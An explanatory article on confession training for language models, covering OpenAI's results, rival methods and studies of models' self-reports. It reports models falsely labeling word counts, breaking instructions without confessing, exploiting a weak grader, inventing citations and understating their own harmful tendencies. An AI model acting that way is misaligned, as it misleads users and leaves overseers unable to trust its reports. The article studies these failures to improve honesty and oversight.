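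One of OpenAI's examples contains something close to a false verification claim. A user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model put a word count after each sentence, although its private reasoning included a note that the counts might be wrong. As published, the third sentence has 20 words but is labeled "12". In its confession, the model reported that it had not met the requirement.

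Across tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess it in an average of 4.4% of all cases. The share of violations it failed to confess depends on how often it broke instructions. That share would be 8.8% if the model broke them in half the cases, and 44% if it broke them in a tenth.

OpenAI also trained a model using a weak grader to score both its answers and its confessions. The model learned to exploit the grader in its answers, which became less accurate, but its confessions became more accurate. By the end of training, it confessed nearly every time it had broken an instruction. OpenAI suggests that telling the truth is easier than inventing a consistent story that satisfies the grader. If so, confession training could work even when no one knows what the correct confession would be.

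That explanation is still an assumption. OpenAI calls the work a limited-scale proof of concept. Most missed confessions occurred when the model was confused or did not realise it had made a mistake, and rewarding honesty cannot make a model confess an error it has not noticed. The tests also measured only whether the model admitted breaking instructions and did not check whether the reasoning it described had taken place.

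*Split Personality Training* (2026) points out that confession training changes the same parameters the model uses for its ordinary work, so it could in theory make that work worse. The paper proposes instead training a separate set of parameters to report honestly and switching them off while the model works.

Models can also confess to behavior they were not trained to show. In *Did you lie?* (2026), Llama-3.3-70B admitted to inventing citations on 8 of 40 relevant questions, and two Qwen models did so on one question each. The paper counts these as false confessions, but that label may be too strict for citations. In Goyal's tests, a Llama model of the same size invented 68.5% of its references, so the admission may have been accurate as a description of the model's general behavior.

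*Strangers to Themselves* (2026) found that models are poor at predicting their own behaviour. When the researchers described a type of situation and asked models how they would act, the answers barely correlated with what the models did (0.04, where 1 would be perfect). The models also understated how often they would behave harmfully. Confessing should be easier than predicting because the model can reread its answer and tool calls, but it can't reread reasoning it never wrote down.
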